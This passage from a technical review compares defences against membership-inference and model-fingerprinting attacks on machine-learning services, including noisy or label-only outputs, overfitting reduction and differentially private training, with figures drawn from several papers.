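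The operator would have to return wrong labels to interfere with such a method. Suppose it replaced 10% of all labels at random. Both images in a pair would keep their labels 81% of the time, so the right candidate's matching proportion would fall from 0.91 to about 0.75, and a runner-up's from 0.41 to about 0.35. The right candidate would still rank first by a wide margin, and the service would give about one customer in ten a wrong answer.

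Restricting the output is more useful against tests that need scores, such as LiRA, Canary and the equal-scores method. *Exposing and Defending Membership Leakage in Vulnerability Prediction Models* (Liao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of disguising the outputs of models that predict whether a piece of code has a security flaw. MemGuard, an older defence, makes changes to the scores that are calculated to mislead a membership classifier. The paper's own defence adds random noise to the raw scores and losses. Neither defence changes the predicted label. In one attack on a model built on CodeBERT, a pretrained model for code, the AUC was 0.995 without a defence, 0.777 with MemGuard and 0.623 with the heaviest noise.

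The undefended result is surprisingly high. A similar attack had an AUC of 0.50 when it used only the scores and 0.73 when it used only the loss, but 0.997 when it used both. The loss is calculated from the scores and the correct label, so it is hard to see why combining them would help so much. Part of what the noise hid may have been a quirk of the experiment.

Noise this heavy, with a standard deviation of 10 on each raw score, also makes the scores nearly useless to customers. If the right label's raw score is 4 higher than the wrong one's, a confidence of about 98%, the noise will reverse their order about 39% of the time. If the service draws new noise for every query, an attacker can send the same record 100 times and average the answers, which reduces the standard deviation to 1. Reusing the same noise for repeated queries would prevent this, but the attacker could then send slightly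 altered copies of the record.

An attacker can also ignore the scores and use only the predicted labels. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) did this in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* to attack HAMP, a defence that replaces a model's scores with random ones in the same order. LiRA, which uses the scores, found only 2.1% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Aerni and colleagues then sent the model 18 shifted or mirrored copies of each record and recorded only whether it classified each copy correctly. A classifier trained on shadow models found almost three times as many members from those 18 results.

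### Reducing overfitting

Membership tests rely on a model treating its training records differently from others, so narrowing this difference should make the tests less effective. In their re-evaluation of LiRA, Jebreel and Sánchez found that standard measures against overfitting made CIFAR-10 classifiers less vulnerable and slightly more accurate. On other datasets, the measures reduced accuracy slightly. For CIFAR-100, they cut the share of members found at a false positive rate of 0.1% from 15.8% to 3.1%, while accuracy fell from 69.3% to 68.2%. For a set of shopping records, the share fell from 4.5% to 0.8% and accuracy from 94.9% to 93.2%.

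Starting from a pretrained model raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 83.6% and lowered the share of records found to 2.4%. Some of that accuracy may come from the newer network design used in that test. Reusing a public model also gives outsiders a pretrained model to identify, even though it protects the operator's records.

These measures have such small drawbacks that most operators should use them. However, they don't guarantee protection, and the figures are averages over whole datasets.

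### Why averages flatter a defence

Aerni and colleagues illustrate the problem with a deliberately bad defence that publishes whether one particular person was in the training data and reveals nothing about anyone else. With 50,000 records, an attack on it has a true positive rate of at most the false positive rate plus 1/50,000. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the true positive rate is at most 0.102%, which looks like excellent privacy. Adding more records would make the defence look even better, though the one person would still have no privacy.

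Defences can leave unusual records much more exposed than ordinary ones. To measure the risk to the most exposed records, Aerni and colleagues added 500 unusual records, such as photographs with wrong labels, each to a random half of 64 training runs. They attacked only these records and adapted the attack to each defence. Across the five defences they tested, the share of members (records used in training) that they found ranged from twice to more than 50 times the share found among ordinary records.

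One of the five defences trains a model only on artificial images produced using another model. It had seemed among the most private of the five, but the attack found 72.2% of the planted members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Another, SELENA, trains several models on different parts of the data, then trains a final model to imitate, for each record, only the models that did not train on it. The attack found 13.8% of mislabelled members when the data held no copies of them, and 52.7% when a correctly labelled copy could also be in the data. The copy exposed the wrong label because the models that the final model imitated on the copy included some trained on the mislabelled photograph.

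Planted, mislabelled photographs are a realistic test because CIFAR-10 already contains mislabelled and ambiguous photographs, which were among its most exposed records. Ordinary records are much safer than these figures suggest, though owners usually can't tell whether their records are ordinary.

*Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (2020) had already argued that earlier evaluations severely underestimated the risk, including evaluations of two defences that had seemed to reduce attack accuracy almost to that of random guessing. It called for tests in which the attacker knows about the defence.

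### Differentially private training

At each training step, DP-SGD calculates the change gᵢ that each record would make to the weights, shrinks any change longer than a limit C, and adds noise before averaging over the B records in the batch:

update = (1/B) · (Σ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise).

If the clipping limit C is 1, DP-SGD shortens a change of length 20 from a mislabelled photograph to length 1, but leaves a change of length 0.5 from a typical photograph as it is. Clipping therefore reduces the influence of unusual records the most, and the added noise helps to hide what remains.

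Differential privacy lowers accuracy, and according to Aerni and colleagues, no current technique achieves both high accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a guarantee of ε = 8 or less. They therefore also tested DP-SGD with so little noise that ε is too large to give a meaningful guarantee. One version was tuned to reach at least 88% accuracy, with ε above 3,000, and another reached 91%, with ε above 100 million. HAMP, the most private of the five other defences, was slightly less accurate than the 88% version and leaked ten times as much about the planted records. Defences about as accurate as the 91% version leaked at least 5.5 times as much as it did.

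DP-SGD can protect training data well in practice without a meaningful privacy guarantee, but that protection failed when Aerni and colleagues raised the model's accuracy to about 92%. By comparison, the ordinary classifiers that Jebreel and Sánchez trained on half of CIFAR-10 reached 93.6%. Some loss of accuracy may be unavoidable, because a model sometimes has to memorise a rare example to recognise others like it.

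*Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (2026) reports a test on genetic data in which several participants trained a model together without pooling their records. With ε = 200, one attack found 30.8% of a participant's members at a false positive rate of at most 1%, while a version of LiRA found none. With ε = 10, neither attack found any. The formula gives no useful limit at either value, so the result at ε = 10 shows only that these two attacks failed and doesn't guarantee protection. Even this evidence may be weak, because the reported percentages are all multiples of 1/13, which suggests that the test may have included only 13 members. An attack that finds a fifth of all members on average would find none of 13 about 5% of the time.

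Developers can also pretrain language models with differential privacy. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a version of Google's Gemma pretrained this way. The researchers gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training passages and checked whether it continued with the next 50. Every earlier Gemma model reproduced some passages, but the researchers detected no memorisation in VaultGemma. This result is weaker evidence about membership than about copying, since Hayes and colleagues found that a test can identify members that are very hard to extract. The differential privacy guarantee is better evidence about membership.

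### Protecting the stage that used the record

If a developer pretrains a model with differential privacy, anyone can fine-tune it on other data without weakening the privacy guarantee for the pretraining records, because fine-tuning doesn't use those records.

Private fine-tuning's guarantee does not cover the pretraining data, which is why TMI still worked after it. Aerni and colleagues saw a related effect in classifiers built on an encoder that had trained on the same photographs without labels. An attack on the encoder found about three times as many members as ordinary LiRA did on the finished classifier. An operator who tests only the finished classifier can therefore miss most of what the encoder leaks.

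If a record appears in both the pretraining and fine-tuning data, both stages must use differential privacy to protect it, and their ε values add up. With ε = 2 in pretraining and 0.5 in fine-tuning, the total is 2.5. Ignoring δ, no test can then detect more than about 1.2% of such records at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

Copies weaken a differential privacy guarantee because it normally covers a single record. If ten websites carry the same chapter and the developer treats each page as a separate record, ε = 1 per page becomes ε = 10 for the chapter, which guarantees almost no protection.

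### Hiding a model also hides it from its owner

Chen and colleagues call for better ways to keep a pretrained model's identity secret, but they also recommend their method as a forensic tool. A developer could use it to find out whether someone has built a weapon classifier on its model, and a third party could trace services built on a pretrained model with a known flaw. Cropping or retraining that stops a rival from copying a service would hinder these investigators just as much.

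Query limits have the same effect, and Hu and colleagues warn that such limits could make LLMPrint less reliable on commercial services. Deliberate evasion is harder. Hu and colleagues found that someone who knew only the general approach almost always failed to defeat a fingerprint, though someone with full knowledge of it could succeed.

Private training creates a similar conflict over training data. It helps a patient hide that they are in a dataset, but it also makes it harder for a novelist to prove that a developer used their book, and it doesn't stop the developer from using it.

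Operators and investigators could avoid part of this conflict if the operator named its pretrained model to the licensor or a regulator and let them compare the weights, without revealing it to the public. But this depends on the operator's cooperation, and the operators who most need checking are the least likely to cooperate.

The table matches each defence to the question it protects.

| Defence | Hides which pretrained model? | Hides whose data? |
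|---|---|---|
| Distorting inputs | Partly | Little evidence either way |
| Query limits and monitoring | Only from tests that need many queries | Only from tests that need many queries |
| Moving the features away | Mostly, in one small test | May help the developer's records but expose the operator's |
| Labels only, or noisy scores | Not from tests that use the top label | Partly, for either dataset |
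| Less overfitting | No | Records used at that stage, on average |
| Private fine-tuning | No | The operator's records only |
| Private pretraining | No | The developer's records, including in later models |
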